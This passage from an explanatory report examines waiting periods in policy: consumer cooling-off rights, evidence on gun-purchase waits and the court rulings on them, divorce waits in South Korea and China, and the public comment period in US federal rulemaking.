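Consumers may rarely cancel because sellers, expecting pressured customers to cancel, don't pressure them in the first place. Sovern finds this implausible because unscrupulous sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens.

The overall cancellation rate doesn't show whether the right to cancel deters sellers from pressuring buyers, because that depends on how often pressured buyers cancel. An overall rate of 1% could mean that 2% of sales involve pressure and half of those buyers cancel, which would make pressure a poor strategy. It could also mean that 40% of sales involve pressure and one in 40 of those buyers cancels, which the seller would barely notice.

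Recent Australian figures look more like the 40% case. In July 2026 the national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), published a review of uninvited selling. According to the ACCC's *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, two-thirds of the people surveyed had felt pressured, and about 40% of those who had bought something in the past two years had regretted it. The law gave these buyers ten business days to cancel, but they reported that only 63% of salespeople had told them so. Some of the regret must have come after that period, for instance when buyers found their solar panels disappointing. Even if the right to cancel deters some pressure selling, a great deal still occurs, though nobody knows how much worse things would be without the right.

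The early American evidence is mixed. Officials and consumer groups told the FTC that complaints had fallen sharply after their states adopted cooling-off laws. Michigan had such a law too, but only seven of the 68 people who complained to its consumer council about doorstep sales had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. Many sellers may not have needed the rule. In a second 1981 survey for the FTC, 53 executives said they knew what their company did before the rule took effect, and 81% of them said it had already let customers cancel.

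The right could help sellers who pressure buyers. In the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling off doesn't work*, chief executive Gerard Brody says salespeople use the cooling-off period as "false reassurance" to close a sale, knowing that very few buyers will use it. His evidence is the centre's legal casework, which consists of sales that went wrong. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought the right made people more willing to buy, and 58% thought it didn't.

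To find out whether the right deters sellers from pressuring buyers, researchers should compare rates of regret, rather than cancellations, in places with and without the right. If sellers behave better where buyers can cancel, fewer buyers there should regret their purchases, even among those who have never heard of the right. The 1981 consumer survey included a similar comparison for telephone sales. In states with a cancellation right, 76.6% of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 69.6% elsewhere. But the samples were small, and people in the states without the right were slightly more likely to believe they had it.

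A regulator could test whether inertia keeps buyers from cancelling by sending a randomly chosen group a reminder before the period ends, with an easy way to cancel. If most of them are satisfied, the reminder should have little effect on how many cancel.

A change in EU law allows a partial test of whether effort deters buyers from cancelling. From 19 June 2026, a 2023 directive requires traders who sell online to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function on their website or app, where buyers can cancel and then confirm in a second step. This makes cancelling easier but doesn't remind buyers to do it. If withdrawals rose after June by more than the usual trend, that would mean effort had been putting people off. If withdrawals stayed flat, buyers could be satisfied with their purchases or could be forgetting to cancel.

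### Making the sale lapse unless the buyer confirms it

Harrison proposes that a contract signed at home should have no force until the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it. Ideally, the seller would not be allowed to contact the buyer in the meantime. If the buyer does nothing, the contract lapses, whereas with a cancellation window it would stand, so inertia works against the seller. The proposal suits pressure selling much better than online shopping, where a buyer who confirms after two days may still not have seen the goods.

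Under an opt-in rule, people who want the product may forget to confirm. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *Knock it off* (2017) acknowledges the objection that opt-in may be "too effective", and recommends a pilot, perhaps among solar panel sellers. In Harrison's own experiment, nobody confirmed without a prompt, and the proposed rule would stop sellers from giving one. Real buyers would surely confirm more often, but how much more is unknown. Someone other than the seller could send a neutral request for a yes or no, which might remind buyers without pressuring them. Mistakes also do buyers less harm under opt-in, because someone who forgot to confirm can usually order again, while an unwanted purchase on credit may take years to pay off.

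Australian officials considered an opt-in rule during a review of consumer law in 2016 and 2017, but left the law unchanged while they gathered more evidence. The ACCC recommended such a rule in 2026. The buyer would have to confirm the purchase within a set period, separately from the sales conversation, before the sale took effect or the seller could process any payment. The ACCC also wants the new rules reviewed within two years of their introduction.

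Energy Consumers Australia's *Statement in response to ACCC unsolicited selling and lead generation report* (2026) expresses disappointment that the ACCC stopped short of a ban. The Consumer Action Law Centre, which campaigned for opt-in in 2016, now wants a ban as well. In the Centre's *ACCC releases blistering report on harms*, chief executive Stephanie Tonkin objects that opt-in relies on the good conduct of salespeople who already break the law.

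That objection applies more strongly to the present law, under which a salesperson who never mentions the cooling-off right usually keeps the sale. If buyers had to confirm their purchases, a salesperson who didn't tell them so would usually lose the sale. Dishonest salespeople could still coach buyers to confirm, or confirm for them, so a regulator would have to decide carefully who collects the confirmation and how.

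## Do waits reduce impulsive acts, and do the reductions last

Waits for gun purchases and divorces both delay an act so that an impulse can pass. In the United States, gun-purchase waits probably reduce gun suicides by a few percent, and the reduction seems to last. Researchers disagree about whether they also reduce homicides. Divorces fell when South Korea and China introduced waits, but South Korea's total was back at its old level a year later, and China's had regained about half of the drop by 2023.

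### Measuring the effect of a gun wait

After a state adopts a waiting period, gun deaths can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a stronger economy. To account for this, researchers use "difference-in-differences", which compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in states that didn't. Suppose gun suicides fall from 200 to 190 in a state that adopts a wait, and rise from 200 to 205 in similar states without one. The estimated effect of the wait is 15 fewer deaths, not 10. That estimate is right only if the first state would also have reached 205 without the wait, which nobody can observe.

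Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, applied this method to every change in state handgun waits between 1970 and 2014. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia as one, had a wait at some point in those years, and a typical wait lasted two to seven days. For state *s* in year *t*, their equation is

log(rₛₜ) = αₛ + λₜ + βWₛₜ + γBₛₜ + δXₛₜ + εₛₜ.

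Here r is the number of deaths per 100,000 adults, α covers permanent differences between states, and λ covers changes that affect every state in the same year. W is 1 if the state has a wait and 0 if it doesn't, and B is the same indicator for background checks on dealers' handgun sales. X stands for other factors that vary, such as poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population, and ε is the variation left unexplained. β is the effect of the wait. A β of about −0.19 means 17% fewer deaths, because e^−0.19 is about 0.83.

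"Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths" (2017) found that gun homicides fell by 17% after states adopted waiting periods, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. Gun suicides fell by 7–11%, or 22 to 35 fewer a year.

States may decide when to adopt a wait based on their own crime rates, so Luca and colleagues also studied waits that Congress imposed. The Brady Act required a five-day wait for handguns from licensed dealers between February 1994 and November 1998, while the federal government built an instant background-check system. Nineteen states had a wait only because of this law. The study again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides, along with a 6% fall in gun suicides. But the Brady Act also required background checks, so the model has to separate the effects of two policies that often began together.

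The suicide estimate didn't hold up when Luca and colleagues let each state follow its own straight-line trend, though the homicide estimate did. If gun suicides were already falling faster in the states that adopted waits, a model without those trends would overstate the waits' effect.

In *The Economic Journal*, Griffin Edwards and colleagues studied changes in state handgun waiting-period laws from 1990 to 2013. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they found 2–5% fewer gun suicides with waiting periods, no corresponding rise in other suicides, and no consistent evidence of fewer homicides. They estimated that about 600 fewer people a year would die if the 32 states then without a handgun wait adopted one.

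Arnold and Priestley (2025) studied gun-purchase waiting periods using county records from 1991 to 2019, which show differences within states as well as between them. Their main result was about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall, according to *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary by the social-science data archive ICPSR. They also controlled for states' other gun laws, using a database that tracks 134 of them, which reduces the risk of crediting the waiting period with the effect of a law that passed alongside it.

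| Study | Data | Gun suicides | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | States, 1970–2014 | 7–11% fewer, but not when each state has its own trend | 17% fewer gun homicides; no significant change in other homicides |
| Edwards and colleagues, as described by the University of Alabama at Birmingham | States, 1990–2013 | 2–5% fewer | No rise in other suicides; no consistent effect on homicides |
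| Arnold and Priestley, as described by ICPSR | Counties, 1991–2019 | About 5% fewer | About 2% fewer suicides overall; larger effect far from states without a wait |

### Why the homicide results disagree

The difference in years can't fully explain the disagreement. The Brady Act test shows a large drop in gun homicides, and its data run from 1990 to 1998, years that Edwards and colleagues also studied.

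The definition of a wait may matter more. Luca and colleagues count states as having a wait if they require a permit for both dealer and private sales, because getting the permit takes time. A permit system also screens buyers, so it could reduce homicides even if nobody cooled off. The researchers controlled for permits separately and found that the effect was not limited to states with permit systems.

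The estimated effect of waits on homicides is sensitive to how states are classified. In 2000, Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook studied the Brady Act by comparing the states it covered with those it exempted. Luca and colleagues object that some of the covered states already had waits and background checks, while others used instant checks instead of a wait. They classified 16 states differently and found a statistically significant fall in homicides, even over the years Ludwig and Cook had examined. The new classification looks more accurate, but an estimate that depends on how 16 states are classified could change again if someone finds another error. The 36 years that Luca and colleagues added to the earlier data contained only 25 changes in waiting laws.

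Violence also changed greatly in the 1990s, at different rates in different states. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for every possible influence, such as policing tactics, drug use and exposure to lead. They found no significant change in homicides without guns, which a general decline in violence should also have reduced. This supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because gun killings rose and fell much more sharply than other killings in this period.

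A 17% fall is also surprisingly large for a delay of a few days. If the wait worked only by stopping people who would otherwise have bought a handgun and killed someone within the week, those people would have to account for about one in six gun homicides. Luca and colleagues suggest that waits may also deter some people with a malevolent but temporary motive from buying a gun at all. Those people would then have no gun in later quarrels either. This makes the figure more plausible, but a legislature that adopts a wait shouldn't count on a fall that large, because another careful study finds no effect.

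### Other methods and other states

If people switch to other methods, a waiting period for guns reduces total deaths by less than it reduces gun deaths. Edwards and colleagues found no sign of such switching. Luca and colleagues found none for homicides, but in some versions of their suicide model, a rise in other suicides appeared to offset part of the fall in gun suicides.

Arnold and Priestley found that waits reduce gun suicides by 5% and total suicides by 2%. About half of US suicides involve a gun, so total suicides should fall by about 2.5% if nobody switches to another method. Taken literally, the gap means that suicides by other means replaced a fifth of the prevented gun deaths, but both of their figures are rounded estimates and the true share could easily be zero.

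People may also avoid a wait by getting a gun somewhere else. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, which suggests that some people closer to the border get guns from the other side. But border counties may differ in other ways, such as how many people already own a gun, so records of where people bought their guns would be a more direct test.

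If cross-border buying is the explanation, the measured effect of waits is smaller than it would be if every state had one. The mortality data record deaths by where people lived, so a state with a wait is still assigned the death of a resident who got a gun in a neighboring state without one. The 5% figure already reflects these deaths. Arnold and Priestley conclude that a national or regional wait would work better, because fewer counties would lie near a state without one.

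### How long the reduction lasts

Postponing deaths by only a few days would barely lower the first year's total and would not change later totals, so it cannot explain any of these reductions. The studies cover decades, and their yearly totals include people who waited, collected the gun and died in a later crisis. A lower total over many years means the wait prevented more deaths than it postponed.

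Some people whose lives a wait saves will still die by suicide after a study ends. But the University of Alabama at Birmingham quotes its professor Joshua Robinson as saying that only about 10% of people who survive a suicide attempt go on to die by suicide. The risk may differ for people who never made an attempt because the crisis passed during the wait, but the figure makes it unlikely that most prevented deaths are only delayed.

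Repeals provide another test, because ending a wait that had only postponed deaths would cause a brief rise in deaths and no lasting change. In a working paper, Hadah and co-authors find that gun suicides rise when states repeal waits. They estimate that waits reduce gun suicides by 12%, or 0.92 per 100,000 people, which is a larger reduction than the earlier studies found, and they find no switching to other methods.

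The paper also reports falls of 37% among white people and 40% among adults over 55. White people account for most US gun suicides, so a 37% fall among them is hard to reconcile with a 12% fall overall unless the estimates come from quite different comparisons. The paper estimates that waits prevent about 3,000 deaths a year, which is roughly the result of applying its rate of 0.92 per 100,000 to the whole US population. Most Americans live in states without a wait, so this figure looks more like the potential benefit of a national wait than the benefit of the present laws.

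Reviews have become more favorable to waits over time. A 2005 review by Hahn and colleagues found inconsistent or statistically insignificant results in seven studies, so an expert panel judged the evidence insufficient, according to Public Health Law Research. The main continuing review is RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy*, now in its fourth edition (July 2024). The 2020 edition found moderate evidence that waits reduce both gun suicides and total homicides. "Moderate" is RAND's second-highest grade, according to its *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). The suicide grade seems reasonable, and Arnold and Priestley have since strengthened the case for it. The homicide grade seems generous because the two main studies conflict so directly.

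### How appeals courts have ruled on gun waits

US courts now decide whether waiting periods for gun purchases are constitutional mostly without considering whether they save lives. The test the Supreme Court set in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) has no obvious place for evidence that waits reduce suicides. A court first asks whether the text of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, covers the conduct that a law restricts. If it does, the court asks whether the law is consistent with the country's history of gun regulation, according to Bloomberg Government.

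In August 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled in *Ortega v. Grisham* that New Mexico's seven-day wait was likely unconstitutional. The majority's reasoning appears in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Murphy, Rowen and Wynosky, 2026), the brief that asked the Supreme Court to strike down Maine's 72-hour wait. The Tenth Circuit held that a law infringes the right to bear arms if it stops people from possessing a gun for a fixed period. It rejected New Mexico's argument that the wait was merely a condition on commercial sales, a kind of rule courts usually presume to be lawful. The court said a wait is no more a condition of sale than the price is. The majority made an exception for buyers whose background checks take more than three days.

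Judge Scott Matheson, who dissented, thought the majority had sidestepped the approach the same court had adopted a year earlier, according to Holland & Hart's *Tenth Circuit Holds That Seven-Day Waiting Period for Firearms Purchases Likely Violates* (2025). He also estimated that the law would save about 37 lives a year, as quoted in the Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Gov. Lujan Grisham statement on court ruling against 7-day waiting period* (2025). That is high compared with the suicide research. Edwards and colleagues' figure of 600 lives across 32 states averages about 19 per state, and New Mexico has far fewer people than the average state. The estimate of 37 probably depends on the disputed fall in homicides.

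The First Circuit disagreed with the Tenth when it upheld Maine's 72-hour wait for gun purchases in April 2026. The decision was unanimous, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72 Hour Waiting Period Law* (2026). The judges reasoned that the text of the Second Amendment doesn't directly cover buying a gun, because buying comes before keeping or carrying. A law on buying is therefore presumptively valid unless the state uses it abusively, and the court saw nothing abusive in a short delay that addresses a documented problem. The court also emphasized that a law-abiding citizen can still get the gun after the wait, the Piscataquis Observer reported.

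Murphy and colleagues, who represented the challengers, argue that this would let states obstruct the right freely as long as they don't block it forever. They add that no state required a wait until the 1920s, and that the early laws existed to give the authorities time to check the buyer. California's first wait, in 1923, lasted one day. The state lengthened it to three days, then five, then fifteen, each time to allow more extensive checks, and its lawmakers did not expressly endorse a cooling-off purpose until 1995. Over 90% of federal background checks now take seconds or minutes, and at least 14 states have dropped their waits since the instant system began. On this account, modern waits serve only to let the buyer's impulse fade.

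The challengers also describe buyers who say they need a gun immediately for protection, including a woman harassed by a stalker. Some states make exceptions for such cases. Minnesota lets the police waive the wait for a buyer who faces a threat, but Maine has no such exception.

At an August 2026 hearing over Colorado's three-day wait, Joseph Michaels, a lawyer for the state, asked how the wait could be unconstitutional if a three-day background check is not (Knighton, 2026, *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court*). The Tenth Circuit's exception suggests an answer similar to the district court's in Maine, that a check investigates the individual buyer, while a flat wait continues after the buyer has passed. Michaels also argued that acquiring a gun is separate from having one. The challengers' lawyer replied that a right to possess guns makes no sense without a right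 to acquire them.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Maine case in October, which left the conflict between the appeals courts unresolved. As is usual, it gave no reasons. The lawsuit continues in a lower court while Maine's wait stays in force, according to WGAN's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* (2026). Vermont's three-day wait is before the Second Circuit, which heard arguments in April 2026.

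New Mexico kept enforcing its waiting period for gun purchases for more than a year after losing in court. In January 2026 the state's attorney general advised in *Attorney General Guidance* (2026) that the wait still applied until the district court decided the scope of its injunction. The court's order protected only the people who had sued, so gun-rights groups filed another case. In November the state agreed to stop enforcing the wait against anyone, according to a press release reproduced in JPFO's *New Mexico Agrees to Halt Enforcement of Firearms Purchase Waiting Period* (2026). The gun-rights writer Cam Edwards (2026) reported in *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* that a federal court halted the law the same month.

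Florida officials conceded in June 2026 that the state's three-day wait was unconstitutional and agreed to a judgment against it. Judge Steven Merryday refused to approve the deal in October because nobody had defended the law, according to Charles (2026), in *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment*. Merryday invited the governor, the legislature and two gun-control groups to take part, and the wait stays in force in the meantime.

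These rulings could improve the evidence. If waits prevent suicides, gun suicides in New Mexico should rise from 2027 relative to those in similar states. One small state has too few deaths for researchers to detect a change of a few percent, but they might detect it by combining data from several states where courts ended the waits. Courts also choose the date for legal reasons, so researchers would worry less that a state dropped its wait because violence was already falling.

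### Divorce waits in South Korea and China

Since June 2008, South Korean couples who divorce by agreement have had to wait one month before a court confirms the divorce, or three months if they have children to care for. The official number of divorces fell from about 124,000 in 2007 to 116,500 in 2008, then returned to about 124,000 in 2009.

Postponement alone could explain the 2008 fall of about 7,500 divorces, because a new wait pushes some divorces from its first year into the second, and 7,500 is only three weeks' worth. The total fell again in 2010, to about 117,000, but without a comparison group, national totals can't show whether the wait was responsible. Some family courts had also been trying out a wait since 2005, which makes the figures for earlier years a poor baseline.

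China's wait, in force since January 2021, makes it harder to divorce by agreement. For 30 days after a couple applies, either spouse can withdraw the application. The couple then has another 30 days to appear together at the registry and ask for the divorce certificate. If they don't, the application lapses, so a couple that does nothing more stays married.

Registered divorces fell by 43%, from about 3.7 million in 2020 to 2.1 million in 2021. They stayed at that level in 2022 and rose to 2.6 million in 2023. Divorces through the courts, which the wait doesn't cover, rose from about 0.6 million in 2020 to 1.0 million in 2023. Total divorces fell from 4.3 million in 2020 to 2.8 million in 2021, then rose to 3.6 million in 2023. About half of the initial fall was reversed by 2023, partly because more couples were divorcing in court.

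The wait may not have caused the other half of the drop in divorces. Some couples hurried to divorce in late 2020 before the law took effect, which raised that year's total and lowered the next one. Marriages had also been declining for years, which left fewer couples to divorce, and the pandemic disrupted both weddings and divorces. Even a lasting drop wouldn't show that couples had reconsidered, since some may have stayed married only because one spouse refused to come back to the registry.

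That possibility is most serious when one spouse is violent. A wait keeps the victim married for longer, and under the Chinese rule the violent spouse can end the process by withdrawing or staying away. South Korean law lets a court shorten or waive the wait in urgent cases, such as when violence would make waiting unbearable. In China the victim must instead sue for divorce, which has no 30-day wait. The Civil Code says a court should grant the divorce if there was domestic violence and mediation fails. But a lawsuit can take much longer than 30 days, the victim has to prove the violence, and Chinese courts often refuse a first petition. The Korean exception is better for someone in danger if the court acts quickly and the victim feels able to ask.

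## What changes while a proposed regulation is open for comment?

The text of a US regulation often changes a great deal between the proposal and the final version. In a comparison of 954 pairs of proposed and final regulations, only about a third of the proposed requirements reached the final version in recognizable wording. It is much less clear how many of these changes public comments caused. A comment that identifies a specific error can influence the agency, because a court may strike down the regulation if the agency ignores the comment. Thousands of similar letters seem to have little effect. Agencies sometimes skip the comment period, or take comments only after the regulation is in effect.

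### From proposal to binding rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the steps for making most US federal regulations, which lawyers call "rules". The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, describing the proposed rule and the law that authorizes it. Anyone can then send in data, views or arguments. The agency must consider these comments and answer the significant ones, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were right. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the rule takes effect at least 30 days later (60 for a major rule, so that Congress has time to object). An agency must follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule.

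The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days, then need much longer to read the comments and answer them.

While a proposed regulation is open for comment, the agency can still change the text, so new information is useful. The 30-day wait begins after the text is final and only gives people time to prepare.

The law treats the comment period separately from the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. An agency needs good cause to skip either one, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a good reason to skip the wait isn't always a good reason to skip comments. A rule that lifts a restriction can take effect immediately, but the agency still has to take comments on it first. Sometimes an agency skips comments but still gives people time to prepare. On 3 June 2026 the government issued work requirements for Medicaid, the public health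 insurance program for people with low incomes, without first proposing them or taking comments. They took effect 58 days later, on 31 July, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026).

### Why agencies answer comments

An agency doesn't have to do what commenters ask, but it takes them seriously, mainly because its opponents can sue. Rao (2026) explains in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation for its choice. A comment puts a fact or an objection into the record that the judges will read, so an agency that ignores a good comment makes its rule easier to challenge in court. Some laws, such as the Clean Air Act, also normally require people to raise an objection during the comment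 period if they want to raise it in court later.

A single comment can help defeat a rule in court, as happened with efficiency standards for stoves and cooktops. The Department of Energy issued the standards in 2024, ruling out a simple type of power supply in favor of a more complex one. Utah and Montana commented that complex parts fail sooner, so people would have to repair and replace their stoves more often. The department had assumed that the change wouldn't affect a stove's lifespan, and it replied that none of the comments justified withdrawing the rule. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the states in *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy*. Judge Oldham (2026) held that the law required the department to weigh lifetime maintenance and performance, and that it hadn't done so.

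The states had an easier task than most challengers because the department had used a fast procedure that required it to withdraw a rule if an opposing comment "may provide a reasonable basis" for doing so. The states also won on the ground that the group whose joint statement supported the rule wasn't representative.

The department had argued that the states sued too late because the 60 days for bringing a challenge began when it published the rule. But comments stayed open for 110 days, so on this reading the right to sue would have expired 50 days before the comment period did, and the department could have ignored anything that arrived in between. That would have greatly weakened the right to comment, since nobody could have gone to court after the department responded. Oldham rejected the department's reading.

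Courts also enforce rules on what the public can comment on and who can comment. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down an entire Transportation Department rule because of a notice-and-comment failure involving a study behind its cost-benefit analysis. The Washington court ruled against the Transportation Security Administration for inviting only airport operators to comment on the screening of aviation workers, the Yale Journal on Regulation reported. The court temporarily left the screening rule in place because removing it immediately could have created security risks.

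When a court finds that an agency broke these requirements, it usually cancels the rule for everyone. In a petition filed on 14 October 2026, the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Act allows that (Supreme Court Report, *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association*, 2026). If the Court limits relief to the people who sued, as in the first ruling against New Mexico's gun wait, an agency could lose a case and keep applying the rule to everyone else, so it would risk much less by ignoring a good comment.

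### How much the text changes

In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, published in March 2026, Leahey, who teaches law at Drexel University, measured change by comparing individual requirements instead of whole documents. Leahey used software to find sentences in Federal Register rules from 2016 to 2026 stating what someone must, must not or may do. The software splits each sentence into an actor ("the operator"), a verb such as "must", an action ("inspect") and an object ("the equipment"). Leahey then paired proposed rules with final ones, using docket numbers and similar records, and matched obligations whose wording was similar enough.

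Across the 954 pairs of proposed and final rules, 32% of the proposed obligations survived. About 13,700 had no match in the final rule, and about 2,050 had a match with modified wording. The final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations that matched nothing in the proposals. Fewer than 1% of the surviving obligations changed in force, for example from "must" to "may". Survival rates differed widely between agencies, at about 57% for the Treasury and 19% for the Interior Department.

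Leahey concludes that rulemaking works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing, because agencies removed obligations more than six times as often as they modified them. But that ratio depends heavily on how rewrites are counted. The software compares wording, not meaning, so it counts an obligation rewritten from scratch as one removal and one addition. If all 6,700 additions were rewrites of this kind, there would be about 7,000 removals and 8,750 modifications. Agencies would still be dropping a lot of what they propose (unless they were merging several obligations into one), but the process would look like heavy editing. The true ratio is probably somewhere in between.

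If an agency finalizes a proposal in two parts, each part will seem to have lost much of the original when paired with it. An abandoned proposal has no final rule to pair with, so the data leave out the biggest change that comments could cause.

### Do comments cause the changes?

Leahey's figures don't connect any change to a comment, so they can't show whether comments caused the changes. Agencies have other reasons to revise a proposal. Their staff keep working on it, the White House reviews important rules before they come out, and courts decide related cases. The presidency also changed hands three times during the years Leahey covers, so some officials were finishing rules that their political opponents had proposed.

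Studies of comments suggest that they have a modest effect. The political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues studied about 1,000 mass comment campaigns, in which an organization has supporters send identical or nearly identical letters, on 21 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA answered the campaigns but didn't make substantive changes in response. This is roughly what one would expect, because courts review whether an agency dealt with an argument, and ten thousand copies of a letter contain the same argument as one. A campaign might still impress a member of Congress, but comparing proposed and final rules wouldn't show that.

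Stuart Shapiro, who studies regulation, found that requests for clarification succeed more often than requests for substantive change. Clarifying a sentence is easy for the agency and may spare it a lawsuit, so even if commenters have a high overall success rate, most of the changes they win could be minor. Clarifications also complicate Leahey's results, because when an agency rewrites a confusing sentence, the software may record one obligation removed and another added although nobody's duties have changed.

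A comment period can be judged by whether it produces deliberation, meaning a real exchange of reasons, as well as by how much the proposal changes. Wendy Wagner and co-authors looked at participation in three agency programs with this test in mind in *Deliberative Rulemaking* (2021). An agency may take a comment seriously and reject it for good reasons, in which case the text stays the same but the decision is better founded. Comments can also have an effect before anyone sends them, because officials who expect a trade association to find every weak point will fix some before publishing the proposal. Leahey suggests that more drafting beforehand may be one reason some agencies' proposals survive better. A high survival rate could therefore mean that the agency ignores comments, or that it has already anticipated them.

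To separate these explanations, researchers would have to trace each change to the comments that asked for it, then check how often agencies made similar changes that nobody requested.

### Comments written by machines

Language models make it easy to word every copy of a form letter differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal website about a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people Weiss asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Campaigns have since adopted the technique. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that a regional air-quality agency in Southern California had received more than 20,000 comments against proposed limits on gas appliances through an advocacy platform that uses AI.

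If an agency weighs arguments instead of counting letters, a flood of disguised copies should have little effect on the final rule. But it does make useful comments harder to find, and the objection about stove parts could have been one item among thousands. It would be more serious if campaigns used models to write thousands of different, plausible-looking technical objections. The agency would have to answer each significant one or risk losing in court, so an opponent could delay a rule almost indefinitely at very little expense. Agencies can also use software to sort and summarize comments, but they remain responsible for its omissions.

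### Skipping the comment period

Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly when an agency uses it to skip comments. The "unnecessary" ground covers trivial rules and those that leave the agency no choice about what to do. The other two grounds, impracticability and the public interest, mostly concern emergencies, and agencies and judges rarely distinguish between the two. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of helicopter safety rules in Hawaii, which a court allowed the government to issue without comment after seven fatal accidents in nine months. An agency that waits six or eight months before acting will usually struggle to convince a court that it faced an emergency.

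A waiting period can cause harm by giving people time to act before a rule takes effect. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, officials expected sellers to rush to raise prices if a price freeze was announced in advance, and a court accepted this as good cause to skip the waiting period. Courts have been much more skeptical outside price controls. When energy regulators claimed that pipeline developers would hurry to build before stricter rules took effect, judges noted that companies plan construction long in advance and asked for evidence that these developers could speed it up.

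Agencies that use the exception often take comments later. With an interim final rule, the agency takes comments after the rule is already binding. A direct final rule, the kind at issue in the stove case, takes effect on a later date unless someone objects. Agencies began using direct final rules for changes they expected nobody to oppose, and for years the EPA would withdraw one after a single objection.

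The most recent figures come from *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Agencies published 1,177 major rules between 20 January 2013 and 20 January 2025. Of these, 128 (about 11%) were interim or direct final rules issued without an earlier proposal, with 116 interim and 12 direct.

| Major interim final rules issued without a proposal, 2013–2025 | Number |
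|---|---|
| Total | 116 |
| Agency cited good cause | 82 |
| Agency asked for comments afterward | 115 |
| Agency received comments | 109 |
| Agency later issued a final rule | 52 |
| Final rule documented how the agency considered the comments | 49 |
| No later final rule | 64 |

The pandemic accounts for much of this. Fifty-five of the 128 rules were responses to COVID-19, and the yearly total rose from at most ten before the pandemic to 45 in 2020. Thirty of the COVID-19 rules set the terms of the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses. Congress had told the agency in charge of the program to skip the comment period.

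The 11% doesn't show that agencies have become more willing to take comments first, even though GAO found that they had issued 35% of major rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. The newer count includes only rules that agencies labelled interim or direct final, so the 128 exclude any rule that an agency issued without a proposal and called simply a "final rule".

### Are later comments as good as earlier ones?

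Mark Seidenfeld, a law professor, argues in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exemption* (2023) that interim final rules should change how courts think about good cause. The public can still comment on an interim final rule, but only after the agency issues it. Judges who treat this as a complete denial of comment overstate the harm and may block rules that are worth having quickly.

GAO's figures give this view some support. Agencies asked for comments on all but one of the 116 rules, and when they issued a final version, they nearly always documented how they had considered the comments. For instance, after hearing from the public, the Education Department changed its rule on forgiving disabled borrowers' student loans.

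Of the 116 rules, 64 never got a final version. Some may not have needed one, such as rules for pandemic programs that have since closed. But the pattern is older than the pandemic. According to an earlier analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, agencies failed to finalize 69% of their interim final rules under President Obama and 82% in President Trump's first term. Agencies gain little by finishing the process once a rule is binding, because they no longer need to answer comments to put it into effect.

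Companies may also have bought equipment or changed their contracts to comply, which makes the agency more reluctant to change the rule again. Seidenfeld's argument would be much stronger if interim final rules lapsed after, say, a year unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a final version. An agency that did nothing would then lose its rule, whereas at present the rule stays in force.

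Suing may not restore the waiting period when an agency puts a rule into effect before taking comments. In July 2025 the EPA used an interim final rule to postpone steel mills' deadlines for cutting toxic emissions to April 2027. It said it had no time to take comments first because some of the deadlines were imminent and the mills couldn't meet them. Environmental groups sued the same month. In October the court refused to suspend the postponement while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Green Groups Lose Bid to Halt Deadline Extension for Steel Rule* (2025). In December the EPA answered the comments it had received and issued a final rule with the same deadlines.

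The court upheld that final rule in July 2026. It found that the EPA had given good technical reasons, such as an emission limit based on incomplete data. It also held that the final rule had superseded the complaint about skipping comments, so it never decided whether the EPA had good cause to skip them. The mills might well have got the same deadlines after an ordinary comment period. But an agency with a much weaker excuse could follow the same steps and have its rule in force for months without having to defend skipping comments in court.

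### Repeals without comment in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has tried to use the good cause exception to remove rules quickly. In April 2025 the president told agencies to repeal regulations that were unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without taking comments. The reasoning was that nobody needs to comment on the repeal of an illegal rule. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, object that in most of these cases the agency, not a court, has decided that the rule is illegal, and that the agency could usually amend the rule instead of repealing it.

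A 1982 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., supports them, holding that whether a regulation is defective is itself a question for public comment. One of the ten decisions, *Loper Bright* (2024), is also in tension with the directive. In it, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Barthold, in *Does the Trump Administration Have "Good Cause" to Skip Notice and Comment?*, argues that an agency whose legal opinion gets no deference shouldn't be able to use that opinion to skip the comment period.

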